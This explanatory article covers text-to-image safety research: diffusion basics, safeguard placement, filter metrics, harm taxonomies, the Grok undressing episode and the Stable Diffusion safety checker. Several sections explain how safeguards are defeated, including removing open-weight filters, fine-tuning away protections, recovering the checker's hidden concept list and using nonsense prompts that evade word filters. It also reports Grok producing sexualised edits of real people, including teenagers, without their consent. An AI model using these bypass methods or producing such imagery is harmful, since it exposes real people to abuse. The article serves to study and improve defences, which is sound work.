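# Text-to-image safety research: how unsafe image generation is studied and filtered

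## How text-to-image systems work and where safeguards can act

A text-to-image model is a program that produces a picture from a written description, usually within a minute. The description, together with any picture the user uploads, is called the prompt. OpenAI's DALL·E 2, Google's Imagen and Stability AI's Stable Diffusion made the technology widely known in 2022, and people now use later models for illustration, advertising, diagrams and photo editing. These models can also produce harmful pictures, such as sexual images of real people, gore, hate imagery and forged documents. Researchers in text-to-image safety study how often this happens, how developers can prevent it, and how to tell whether a safeguard works.

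Nearly every safeguard attaches to one particular step in the making of a picture, so the steps come first.

### From prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion generates images from text prompts such as "a photograph of an astronaut riding a horse", the example Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) used in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*. It is a diffusion model, meaning that it makes an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise step by step. Truong, Dang and Le (2024) explain in *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* that the training program adds noise to a real picture in stages until nothing of the picture remains, and a neural network learns to estimate the noise so that it can be removed. A network that does this well at every stage can start from pure noise and produce a new picture.

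A text encoder first turns the astronaut prompt into vectors, which are lists of numbers. The program then generates a grid of random noise. In the design behind Stable Diffusion, introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021), this grid is a compressed representation of the image. If each side shrinks by a factor of 8, an image of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64. At each denoising step, the network estimates the noise from the noisy grid and the prompt vectors, and the program subtracts part of that estimate. Early diffusion models needed about 1,000 steps. Later methods skip most of them, and Jeon (2023) ran the astronaut prompt with 50 in *Stable Diffusion Inference with Diffusers (low-level)*. Finally, a decoder converts the clean grid into pixels in a single pass.

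Because the starting noise is random, the same prompt produces a different image each time. A prompt may produce a harmless image on one try and an unacceptable one on the next, so a safety test that generates only one image per prompt provides weak evidence.

### Guidance

Left to itself, a diffusion model follows the prompt rather loosely. Developers correct this with guidance, which steers each denoising step towards the prompt. The usual method is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, devised to replace an earlier technique that needed a separate image classifier. At every step the network makes two estimates of the noise, one with the prompt and one with a blank prompt, and the program combines them. In the form that Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021), in *GLIDE*, used for text prompts, the combination is:

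$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_{\text{blank}} + s \cdot (\epsilon_{\text{prompt}} - \epsilon_{\text{blank}})$$

The difference in the brackets is what the prompt changes about the estimate, and the guidance scale *s* sets how far to exaggerate that change. Suppose that at one point of the grid the blank estimate is 0.20 and the estimate with the prompt is 0.30. With *s* = 0 the result is 0.20, and the prompt has no effect. With *s* = 1 it is 0.30. With *s* = 7.5, the value in Jeon's astronaut example, it is 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.10 = 0.95, well past anything the network estimated. (Ho and Salimans write the same rule with a weight *w* that equals *s* − 1, so guidance strengths from different papers are not always comparable.)

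One network can make both estimates because the developers blanked out some of the captions during its training. For GLIDE, OpenAI's early text-to-image model, they blanked out 20% of them in a late stage of training. At a high scale, the pictures match the prompt better but are less varied.

The formula can also steer an image away from a concept. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022) proposed, roughly, adding a third estimate for a concept the developer wants to avoid and pushing each step away from it. Newer models can make this harder. The model card of Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [dev]*, a 32-billion-parameter model from a close relative of the diffusion family, lists "guidance distillation", meaning that the developer trained the network to give the guided estimate directly. There is then no separate blank estimate, so a safeguard written for the two-estimate formula probably needs some redesign.

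### CLIP and cosine similarity

Several safeguards must judge whether a picture matches a phrase, and the standard tool for this is CLIP, a model that maps pictures and texts to vectors so that matching ones lie close together. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million pictures from the internet with their accompanying texts. For each batch of pairs, training moved the vectors of each true pair closer together and those of every wrong pairing in the batch further apart.

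"Close together" here means having a high cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between two vectors and ranges from −1 to 1. It equals the sum of the vectors' entry-by-entry products divided by the product of their lengths. Real CLIP vectors have hundreds of entries, but this example uses two. If the astronaut picture has the vector (3, 4) and the caption "an astronaut on a horse" has (4, 3), the products add up to 12 + 12 = 24, each vector has length 5, and the similarity is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96. If the caption "a bowl of soup" has the vector (4, −3), the products add up to 12 − 12 = 0, so its similarity to the picture is 0.

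A developer can therefore build a crude detector for any concept by writing down a phrase and choosing a threshold. Rando and colleagues read the code of Stable Diffusion's original image filter and found that it worked this way, with 17 stored concepts.

### Image generation inside a chat model

In March 2025 OpenAI added image generation to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), it is an autoregressive model rather than a diffusion model. It generates an image piece by piece, with each piece depending on the previous ones, as a language model does with text. For safety, the new kinds of input matter more than the new generation method. A Stable Diffusion user typically supplies one self-contained description. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) explains that the new system uses the whole conversation, so a user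 can ask for a cat, then give it a hat, then move it to another city. The system can also alter photographs that users upload.

Both features make a prompt harder to judge. "Now do the same with the second photo" can only be judged together with the earlier messages and the photo. The photo may also show a real person who never agreed to the edit. At launch, OpenAI refused all edits to realistic photographs of children, even when the request was harmless. The problem has grown as later models have become better at editing. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports that edits keep more of the original detail, and warns that the added realism would, without safeguards, allow more convincing deepfakes. OpenAI has since issued a card for version 2.6.

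A chat model can decline a request before calling the image generator, which gives the developer an extra check on the prompt.

### Five places for a safeguard

Researchers classify safeguards differently. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) divides them into interventions during training and filters during use, while *NSFW-Classifier Guided Prompt Sanitization for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) counts four strategies, not including prompt filters. A developer can intervene at five points: the training data, the weights, the sampling process, the prompt and the finished image.

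Removing unsafe pictures from the training data reduces unsafe output but still leaves a good deal of it. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on collections that differed in size and in their share of unsafe pictures. Their classifiers judged 26.4% of the output unsafe when that share was 9.6%, and 16.6% when it was zero. This is less encouraging than what Rando and colleagues thought in 2022, which was that cleaning the data would likely do much more than any filter on the output. Cleaning is also a poor way to repair an existing model, because retraining Stable Diffusion takes more than 150,000 hours of computing on A100 chips, according to *NSFW-Classifier Guided Prompt Sanitization for Safe Text-to-Image Generation*.

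Changing the weights, the numbers a network learns in training, costs far less. A developer can continue training on chosen examples (fine-tuning) or use concept erasure, which alters the weights so that the model no longer draws a chosen concept. *When Safety Collides* (2026) notes that such edits may also lower picture quality for harmless prompts. Safeguards in the sampling process, such as the reversed guidance described above, need no training and leave the weights unchanged.

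The last two places where safeguards can act are outside the model. A prompt filter can block a request before an image is generated, and an image filter can withhold a finished image. An image filter has the advantage of checking the image itself, since the prompt does not always reveal what it will contain.

Companies that run a model on their own servers can put safeguards in all five places at once. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) calls this layering "defence-in-depth", because when one safeguard fails, another may still hold. OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 lists filtered training data, a language-model check on the request, and a monitoring model that inspects text, uploaded pictures and output. On prompts that OpenAI designed to produce forbidden images, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the two models that the card covers, returned a safe picture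 77.0% of the time, the system blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% got through. For sexual content, almost all the protection came from checks around the model, and very little from the model's own tendency to draw something harmless. The system blocked 89.1% of those cases, and the model returned a safe picture in only 10.4%.

### What survives on a home computer

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and alter, and doing so no longer takes special equipment. Black Forest Labs (2025), the German company behind the FLUX models, published a version of FLUX.2 [dev] for consumer graphics cards. According to the company's *FLUX.2* code page, smaller models released in January 2026 make a picture in less than a second on such cards.

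Only two of the five safeguards are part of a downloaded model's weights: the effects of cleaning the training data and any changes the developer made to the weights directly. The prompt filter, the image filter and any steering during sampling are separate code, which anyone running the model can leave out. Stable Diffusion's public code, for example, included an image filter that users could remove.

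Developers of open-weight models therefore concentrate on safeguards they can build into the model or release with it. Black Forest Labs (2026) reports that it filters known child sexual abuse material out of its training data with the help of the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, and then fine-tunes its models in several rounds to suppress certain concepts. It also supplies filters, which its licence requires users to run. The company has a legal claim against offenders it can identify, but no technical means of stopping the rest. NVIDIA, which also distributes a Black Forest Labs model, tells users to set up content filtering, abuse monitoring and access controls themselves.

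Further training can weaken even the two safeguards in the download. Anyone with the weights can do this, and Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* reports that people have already fine-tuned several image models to generate illegal content. Fine-tuning can also make a model less safe by accident. When Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned a model on entirely safe pictures, its unsafe output rose by 8.7 percentage points. The operator of a hosted service can suspend an account or quickly tighten a filter, but nobody has that control over a model on someone else's disk.

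### Measuring a filter

Three numbers measure how well a filter performs. Recall is the share of unsafe items the filter catches. Precision is the share of flagged items that are unsafe. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items the filter flags.

OpenAI's 2025 addendum contains a usable example: the classifier that looks for realistic photographs of children among uploaded pictures, so that the system can refuse to edit them. The test set held close to 4,000 pictures, 1,113 of them such photographs, and OpenAI reported a recall of 0.97 and a precision of 0.80. If the total was exactly 4,000, those rates imply roughly these counts:

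| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic photo of a child | 1,080 | 33 | 1,113 |
| Any other picture | 270 | 2,617 | 2,887 |
| Total | 1,350 | 2,650 | 4,000 |

The classifier's recall is 97% (1,080 of 1,113) and its precision is 80% (1,080 of 1,350). OpenAI did not report the false positive rate, but it works out to about 9% (270 of 2,887). The classifier leans towards flagging because OpenAI tuned it to label doubtful cases as children.

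Precision is the number most likely to mislead, because it depends on how common the target is. More than a quarter of the pictures in this test were photographs of children. If the share among real uploads were 1%, then out of 100,000 uploads the classifier would catch 970 of the 1,000 photographs of children and wrongly flag about 9,260 of the other 99,000 pictures. Its precision would drop from 80% to about 9%, with no change in recall or the false positive rate.

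Safeguards that catch more unsafe images usually also do more over-blocking, which means refusing requests or withholding images that break no rule. OpenAI measured this tradeoff when it tested GPT-4o's image generation on conversations from red-teaming, the deliberate search for inputs that make a system fail. With only the prompt and output filters running, 4.5% of results were unsafe and the system wrongly refused 5.9% of acceptable requests. When the chat model could also refuse, the unsafe share fell to 2.9% and wrongful refusals rose to 14.4%. On prompts meant to resemble ordinary use, letting the chat model refuse made little difference. Wrongful refusals stayed below 1%, and about 7% of results were unsafe in both setups.

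## What counts as an unsafe image

To calculate recall, precision and the false positive rate, someone must first sort the test images into safe and unsafe. It is fairly easy to judge whether an image is a "realistic photograph of a child", but hard to judge whether it is "unsafe", because people use that word for at least four things: what an image shows, whom it shows and whether that person consented, what its words and symbols mean, and how someone could use it.

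A filter that looks for nudity and blood will withhold a medical textbook's photograph of a naked patient with a rash and a newspaper's photograph of dead soldiers in a trench, though most people would allow both in those settings. It will also let through some images that have a victim. For example, a man may copy a stranger's photo from social media and have an image generator change her clothes to a swimsuit, or an employee may generate a receipt for a restaurant dinner that never took place. The swimsuit picture may look just like a holiday advertisement, and the receipt is black type on white paper.

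### What the picture shows

The oldest of the widely used lists comes from *Safe Latent Diffusion*, the 2022 paper that proposed steering images away from a concept. It also introduced I2P ("inappropriate image prompts"), a set of 4,703 prompts in seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. Borrowing from earlier work on documenting datasets, the paper defined "inappropriate" as material that, viewed directly, "might be offensive, insulting, threatening, or might otherwise cause anxiety". This definition depends on the viewer's reaction, which the paper acknowledges differs between cultures and between people. A professional artist and a four-year-old need different limits, so the paper offered its safeguard in four strengths, the weakest of which may leave the nudity in an oil painting unchanged.

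The paper needed a narrower definition for its measurements. It counted nudity as inappropriate only where a classifier found exposed genitals, and it deliberately allowed other provocative images. This rule excludes the image of the stranger in the swimsuit but may well include the one of the textbook patient.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, defined each of their 14 subcategories and had people record which visible elements made each generated picture risky. The definitions and the recorded reasons sometimes conflict. Their definition of explicit pornography requires an intent to arouse, which would exclude the textbook patient. But one recorded reason, covering about 38% of that subcategory, is exposed genitals, breasts or buttocks "regardless of context or artistic intent", which would include the patient. The definition for blood has no such conflict because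 it covers any image featuring blood, including medical and anatomical ones. The photograph of the soldiers would count as unsafe under that definition and also under weapons and conflicts, where warzones are among the recorded reasons.

One defence of this bluntness is that a generated war photograph does not record a real event, so the usual reason for publishing a terrible picture, that it shows something that happened, does not apply. Another is that the operator of an image generator seldom knows where a picture will end up. The case for bluntness is weaker in medicine, where a generated drawing of a wound can teach a student as well as a photograph can.

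### Three lists compared

*T2ISafety* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) has the longest of the three lists, with 12 tasks and 44 categories in the three domains of toxicity, privacy and fairness. The table shows which subjects have a category or subcategory in each list.

| | I2P | T2ISafety | T2I-RiskyPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Violence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shocking or disturbing images | Yes | Yes | Yes |
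| Illegal activity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hate | Yes | Yes | No |
| Harassment or humiliation | Yes | Yes | No |
| Self-harm | Yes | Yes, under violence | No |
| Public figures | No | Yes | Politicians and officials only |
| Identity documents | No | Yes | No |
| Copyright and trademarks | No | Yes | Yes |
| Political criticism and satire | No | No | Yes |
| Balance of gender, age and race | No | Yes | No |
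| Consent of the person shown | No | No | No |

The figure of 44 needs a caution. Eleven of the categories are demographic groups, such as "male", "elderly" and "Latino", and a picture of an elderly man is not unsafe. Li and colleagues use these groups to measure whether a model favours some kinds of people when the prompt does not specify any. They sort the people in the generated pictures into *n* groups and calculate

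$$D = 1 - \frac{H(P)}{\log n}, \qquad H(P) = -\sum_x P(x)\log P(x)$$

where *P*(*x*) is the share of people in group *x*. An even split gives 0, and a model that always draws the same group scores 1. If 90 of 100 people come out male and 10 female, *H* is 0.325, log 2 is 0.693, and *D* is 0.53. The yardstick is an equal split, so a model that drew the five racial groups in the proportions of almost any real country would score as somewhat unfair. Whatever one thinks of that choice, the result describes a model's output as a whole. An image filter, which judges one picture at a time, cannot use it.

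That leaves 33 kinds of content, 22 under toxicity and 11 under privacy. The privacy domain covers politicians, celebrities, entrepreneurs and intellectuals, five types of identity document, and copyright and trademark infringement. It has no entry for an ordinary person's likeness, though an image that mistreats a private person might still count as bullying, public shaming or sexual harassment. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their work underexplores deepfakes and other misinformation.

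T2I-RiskyPrompt oddly has no category for hate, harassment or self-harm, yet it counts any picture of a political leader as risky, even an official portrait, along with imagery that mocks a political system. This is because Zhang and colleagues derived the list from seven usage policies, those for DALL·E 3, Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and FLUX and those of Microsoft, Meta and Google. Li and colleagues also drew on company policies, along with recent regulations. I2P's definition came from research instead, though *Safe Latent Diffusion* notes that OpenAI's content policy for DALL·E reflects the same idea.

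Company policies are a reasonable starting point for defining unsafe images because they are public and are the rules that a filter in a commercial service has to enforce. Zhang and colleagues add that fixed definitions leave annotators less room for their own cultural assumptions. A small group of researchers writing its own list of harms would hardly have a better mandate.

But a company writes its policy partly to protect itself. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this by grouping their risks into content that offends users, content that creates legal liability for companies, and content that stirs up public controversy. Most readers would call only the first group "unsafe". Yet the average score they report for each model gives all 14 subcategories equal weight, so a recognisable car maker's logo counts as much as explicit pornography. *InGuard* (2026) similarly criticises safety benchmarks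 in general for labelling which risks a prompt carries but not how severe they are.

Policies also change, sometimes within a week and under pressure. If company policy defines harm, an abusive edit counts as harmless until the company forbids it. Policy is therefore a poor standard for deciding whether a service's rules are good enough, though it is a sensible one for checking whether the service follows them. The events on X in the winter of 2025–26 showed the difference between these two uses.

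### Consent and the Grok episode

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, has a public account on X, the social network that xAI owns. Users can ask it to alter a picture by replying to the post that contains it. In late December 2025, people began using it to undress strangers in pictures. Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that the account posted more than 4.4 million images between that day and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

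Three groups estimated how many of the pictures were sexual. For *Grok Unleashed*, a report by the research organisation AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) collected 20,000 Grok images from 25 December to 1 January and had a Google vision model describe them. The model found people in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis, in 53% of the images, and most of those people were women. About 2% of the images showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger. Conger and colleagues, writing for *The New York Times*, ran two AI models over 525,000 images and estimated that sexualised pictures of women made up at least 41% of the total, or 1.8 million.

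The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning non-profit, produced the highest estimate, about three million sexualised images. It classed 12,995 of a random sample of 20,000 images as sexualised, according to the table reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, and scaled that share up to all of the account's output. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, from which the Center estimated a total of more than 23,000. Because that estimate is based on only 101 images, chance alone could shift it by about a fifth in either direction.

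The estimates differ partly because the groups counted different things. The *Times* counted only women. The Center included men and children, and Conger and colleagues report that its definition covered sexual positions, revealing clothing (including swimwear) and fluids meant to look sexual. None of the three groups measured how many images were made without consent, although the outcry was about consent. The Center's three million would include an image a woman requested of herself in a new bikini, as well as an image of a fictional bikini model.

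The best clue about consent is who was asking. Bouchaud found that in 97.5% of the replies that called on Grok, the caller had not written the original post. That figure covers every kind of reply, including plain questions, and image requests made up at least a quarter of all the mentions of Grok that Bouchaud collected. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated content, did try to count non-consensual images and found roughly one a minute in the stream it observed on 31 December, before the episode peaked. There is no good estimate for the whole episode, but a small number seems unlikely given this evidence.

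Most of the people affected were probably not famous. Public figures appeared in only 6% of Bouchaud's images, so a category list that protects politicians and celebrities would have missed nearly everyone. Bouchaud also describes teenagers who posted a photo of themselves and asked for an edit, for example to appear as a ballerina. Strangers then replied with demands for sexualised or degrading versions, and Grok produced them.

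Consent is difficult to build into a filter because it depends on the particular person and use, and it can't be seen in the image itself. The issue is not limited to sexual images. One edit that Bouchaud found put a girl in an SS uniform, and Indicator describes an edit of the body of a woman who had just been killed. A system can check for signs that often accompany a lack of consent, such as a photograph of a real person posted by somebody else. Otherwise, the operator can forbid a whole class of images regardless of consent, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it refused all edits to realistic photographs of children.

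X moved towards a rule of that second kind in steps. On 8 January it restricted Grok's image generation to paying users. About a week later it said that Grok's account would no longer make images of real people in revealing clothing. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that X blocked such edits to photographs worldwide, but blocked newly generated pictures only where they were illegal. The rule presumably stopped a swimwear designer from editing a photo of herself, which is over-blocking. It also let some of the abuse continue, since Conger and colleagues found that Grok still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece bathing suits.

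The restrictions seem to have had a large effect on X itself. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that a share it was tracking had fallen below 10% by 13–14 January. Grok's own website and app could still produce full nudity and sexual acts. After X announced its limits, nine Reuters reporters ran dozens of prompts, and Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026) reports that the abuse was still possible. In June 2026 WIRED found sexualised deepfakes of famous women still on Grok's service, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. One video showed Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, dancing in a bikini. She had sued xAI in January over earlier deepfakes.

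AI Forensics took its findings to the European Commission and EU legislators, with recommendations for both. The EU has since banned AI "nudification" apps. The ban was introduced by an amendment to the EU's AI Act and also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It began to apply on 2 December 2026, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works.

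### Words and symbols

Bouchaud's sample also contained Nazi flags and propaganda for the terrorist group ISIS, both of which France and Germany strictly regulate. Such pictures are unsafe because of what their symbols mean, but the same flag may be acceptable in a history lesson. Even trained annotators often disagree about whether an image is hateful or contains stereotypes.

The same problem arises when the only offensive part of a picture is the writing in it. Early diffusion models could hardly spell, but newer ones can put a legible sentence on a sign or a T-shirt. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (Kumar, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2025) showed that they will write slurs and insults just as legibly. Its benchmark, ToxicBench, combines 218 sentence templates with 437 offensive words. A typical template asks for a little panda holding a sign, with a gap for the word. Such a picture contains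 little that a filter trained to find nudity or violence could detect. One such filter caught between 6% and 16% of the offensive pictures, depending on which of five models had generated them. Stable Diffusion's image filter caught 27% to 46%, probably because the CLIP model inside it had learned some connection between written words and their meaning.

The obvious remedy is to extract the text from the image with character recognition and run it through a toxicity classifier. This caught 91% on pictures from FLUX, which spells most accurately of the five models. It caught just under half on pictures from SDXL, an older version of Stable Diffusion, because the software can miss a misspelled word that a person would still understand.

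Even the 91% is inflated, because Kumar and colleagues started with 2,954 slurs and kept only those that a classifier from the same toxicity toolkit scored above 0.9 for offensiveness. The test therefore leaves out words whose meaning depends on the scene. Their example is "yellow fever", which names a viral disease when it appears on a hospital wall but can be a remark about sexual preference when it appears next to people of a certain ethnicity. A filter has to consider the words and the picture together to tell the two uses apart.

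Kumar and colleagues also tried to fix the model itself by retraining Stable Diffusion 3's text encoders to treat offensive words like harmless ones that resemble them. Whether this worked depends on the measure. The number of letters that differ between the requested word and the closest stretch of text in the picture rose by 2.05 for offensive words and only 0.75 for harmless ones. But a score for how many of the right characters appear fell more for harmless words (from 90 to 60) than for offensive ones (from about 93 to 69), a loss that users who want correctly spelled text would notice.

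### Harmless parts, harmful whole

"Yellow fever" becomes offensive through its surroundings. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*, studied the same effect with objects. A syringe is an ordinary thing to draw, and so is a heap of white powder, but a picture with both suggests drug use. In their notation *F* equals 1 for something safe and 0 for something unsafe, *G* is the image generator, and *v*₁ and *v*₂ are two concepts. Harm by combination then means

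$$F(v_1) = 1, \qquad F(v_2) = 1, \qquad F(G(v_1 \oplus v_2)) = 0$$

where ⊕ stands for drawing both in one scene. The tester counts a failure only if both concepts are visible and the picture carries the harmful meaning. Without the first condition, a clumsy model that forgot the powder would get credit for being safe.

To find such pairs, the researchers had a language model propose candidates while playing people of different faiths, ages and occupations, since a combination that insults one group may mean nothing to another. Experts then kept 51 pairs, of which 14 concern hate and discrimination, the largest group, and 12 concern violence. The team wrote about 20,000 prompts and tested 13 models. The models that followed instructions best were also the worst at avoiding harmful meanings. FLUX.1 drew what the prompt asked for in 99.35% of cases and avoided the harmful meaning in 1.57%.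 The problem persisted when testers asked a system to merge two harmless pictures or to add something harmless to an existing picture.

Some of the pairs are open to dispute. The researchers read a child in an arcade as underage gambling, but in many places a child in an arcade is just playing a video game. The formula can't settle such disputes because it takes *F*, the judgement of what is safe, as given. A list of forbidden pairs would also be of limited use. A thousand everyday concepts make 499,500 pairs, nearly all of them innocent, and a detector that the researchers trained on some harmful pairs did worse on pairs that were not in its training data.

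### What a picture lets someone do

None of these criteria covers the forged receipt, which shows nothing shocking, depicts nobody, contains no offensive words and has no suspicious combination of elements. Two of the category lists mention counterfeiting under illegal activity, but T2I-RiskyPrompt's definition covers pictures that depict unlawful acts, which includes a drawing of a forger at his desk but not the forged receipt itself.

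*FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) names this kind of risk "functional visual harm" and defines it as risk from what a generated image enables, rather than only from what it depicts. One example is a cheerful cartoon poster that gives dangerous advice about taking medicine. The child-friendly style makes the poster more harmful because a child might follow the advice.

They distinguish five functions. Action enablement helps someone understand, plan or carry out a harmful act, as a clear diagram of a dangerous procedure would. Evidence fabrication, which includes the receipt, produces false records, credentials or proof. Interface simulation imitates a digital interaction to deceive people, as a false login page does. Authority mimicry uses the look of an institution or profession to make misleading information more credible. Persuasive packaging tailors harmful content to a particular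 audience so that it will convince or spread. The benchmark crosses these functions with ten subject areas, from chemical and biological risks to financial fraud, and contains 669 prompts, which current image generators rarely refuse.

A definition this broad could classify any diagram or document as unsafe, so Zhu and colleagues also worked out how a detector might apply it. For each function, a picture must have the relevant content, the harm must be substantial, and the way the picture is drawn must support that harm. A picture is exempt if something in it neutralises the danger. A convincing receipt for a large sum probably meets all three conditions, but printing "SPECIMEN" across it would presumably make it exempt.

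The purpose of a picture is often hard to tell, though. It is clearer in the benchmark than in practice, because human reviewers accepted a prompt only if it had a clear harmful objective, and a real forger has no reason to mention one. An accountant preparing a training course and an employee padding his expenses could request a fake receipt in the same words and get the same image.

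## How prompt filters and image filters work

Stable Diffusion 1.4 came with an image filter called the safety checker, which its developers added three days before the model's public release in August 2022. They published the code without describing what it did. The checker is crude by current standards, but its arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand, and much of the later research on filters has been an attempt to fix its weaknesses.

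### The Stable Diffusion checker

Rando and colleagues reconstructed the design from the code. After the model makes a picture, CLIP's image encoder turns it into a vector of 768 numbers. The program calculates the cosine similarity between this vector and each of 17 stored vectors, which encode forbidden words or phrases. Each stored vector has its own threshold, between 0.18 and 0.22. If any similarity exceeds its threshold, the user gets a black rectangle instead of the picture.

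CLIP seldom gives a real picture and a fitting phrase a similarity much above 0.3, so even 0.20, an angle of about 78 degrees, can indicate a match. The filter's decision therefore depends on small differences in similarity.

The checker also stores three "special care" vectors, all of which describe children. When a picture is close to one of these, the program lowers the thresholds for the 17 forbidden concepts. In the code that Boykis (2022) quotes in *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter*, each concept *i* gets a score:

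$$\text{score}_i = \text{similarity}_i - \text{threshold}_i + a$$

The adjustment *a* is normally 0 and becomes 0.01 after a special-care match. The program withholds the picture if any of the 17 scores is above zero. (An appendix by Rando and colleagues has the two values of *a* the wrong way round, but their main text agrees with the code.)

In a hypothetical example, one beach picture shows a woman alone and another shows a woman with her young daughter. Both pictures have the same similarity scores for two of the forbidden concepts, A and B, but only the second matches a special-care vector.

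| | Similarity | Threshold | Score, woman alone | Score, woman with daughter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept A | 0.185 | 0.190 | −0.005 | +0.005 |
| Concept B | 0.170 | 0.210 | −0.040 | −0.030 |

The user sees the first picture and gets a black rectangle in place of the second. The daughter's presence alone doesn't block a picture. A picture of a child building a sandcastle would also match a special-care vector, but it would pass as long as none of the 17 scores rose above zero.

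The code contained only the vectors, not the words behind them. Rando and colleagues recovered the words by running a long list of candidates through the same CLIP encoder and looking for identical vectors. This took about a minute on a graphics card that rents for less than a dollar. They identified 15 of the 17 exactly and came close on the other two. All 17 concerned sex or nudity, so the checker let violence and gore through. It even let through violent pictures of children, because a special-care match only makes the filter stricter about sexual content.

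Even for nudity, a single vector summarizes a whole picture poorly. If CLIP's vectors had just two entries, one for nudity and one for street scenery, a plain nude would have the vector (1, 0), the same vector as the phrase "nudity", so their similarity would be 1. A busy street with the same nude figure on a billboard might have the vector (1, 3). Its similarity to the phrase would be 1/√10, or about 0.32, though the figure is just as explicit. The rest of the scene lowers the similarity, and attackers have made use of this.

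The vector also encodes associations unrelated to the policy. Rando and colleagues asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, and the checker blocked 8 of 15 attempts. It blocked none when they replaced his name with Joe Biden's or with "a man". Boykis could only guess why the checker blocked a harmless picture of dolphins, since the black rectangle shown in its place does not indicate which concept matched. Rando and colleagues suggested cutting the picture into parts and checking each one, or retraining CLIP so that explicit content counts for more in the vector.

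### The dispute over the secret list

The developers had hidden the words on purpose, and they gave two different reasons. They told Rando and colleagues, who had shared their findings, that they wanted to spare users from reading explicit terms. In *Add safety module functionality to readme*, a proposed addition to Stable Diffusion's model card, the Hugging Face user natolambert wrote that the words were hidden to make reverse-engineering less likely. (Hugging Face hosts open models and maintains the software library that contains the checker.) Commenting on the proposal, another user asked for at least broad hints about what the filter detected besides nudity, explaining that people might want to be sure that it stopped certain things, or to know whether it was hiding too much.

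Rando and colleagues agreed that sparing users was a valid reason to hide the list, but thought the harm of hiding it was greater. For instance, a company building a children's drawing app on Stable Diffusion could not tell that it needed a separate filter for violence. They also cited an old computer security principle that a system should stay safe even when outsiders know how it works, and warned that a hidden list could be used for censorship.

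Their argument is stronger. A sentence saying that the filter covered only sexual content would have warned other developers without exposing anyone to an explicit word. Secrecy could not protect the list for long either, because every user received the vectors and could test guesses against them. It may protect a hosted service better, since outsiders can only submit prompts and see the results. The checker's documentation remained thin. CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* has "More information needed" under training data, testing data and results.

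### Word lists and text classifiers

The simplest prompt filter is a list of forbidden words. It checks the text as typed, needs no training and takes almost no time. *Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) reports that the commercial image services Midjourney and Leonardo.ai appeared to use such lists. A list catches only the words on it, so an unlisted synonym gets through. A careless list also blocks innocent words that contain a forbidden one, such as "Sussex", which contains "sex".

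Text classifiers also read the typed prompt, but they learn from examples that people have labelled safe or unsafe. Liu and colleagues note that this requires many labelled examples, and that adding a new subject, such as the name of a newly elected president, means retraining the classifier. OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon have all offered general text classifiers that a developer can place in front of an image generator. A developer can also ask a general language model whether a prompt is harmful, which requires no special training but means running a much larger model on every request.

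All these filters check only the words of a prompt, but the image generator works from the vectors that the text encoder makes from those words. A string of apparent nonsense can produce nearly the same vectors as an explicit request, so it may get past the filter. Several research groups have therefore built detectors that check the vectors.

### Latent Guard

Latent Guard also uses a list of forbidden concepts, but it compares meanings instead of spellings. A small layer added to the generator's text encoder produces one vector for the prompt and one for each concept. If the prompt's vector is close enough to any concept's vector, the filter blocks the request.

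To train the layer, Liu and colleagues had a language model write prompts around 578 harmful concepts, then write a harmless version of each prompt with as few changes as possible. For example, a sentence about a man being murdered becomes one about him being kissed. Contrastive training, the method also used for CLIP, then pulls each concept's vector towards the prompts that contain it and pushes it away from the harmless versions and from prompts about other concepts.

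The layer performs much worse without the twins in its training data. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe prompt gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When unsafe prompts used synonyms for the listed concepts, the AUC was 0.914 with the twins and 0.607 without them, presumably because the layer trained without them had learned to recognise the typical subject matter of unsafe prompts more than the harmful element itself.

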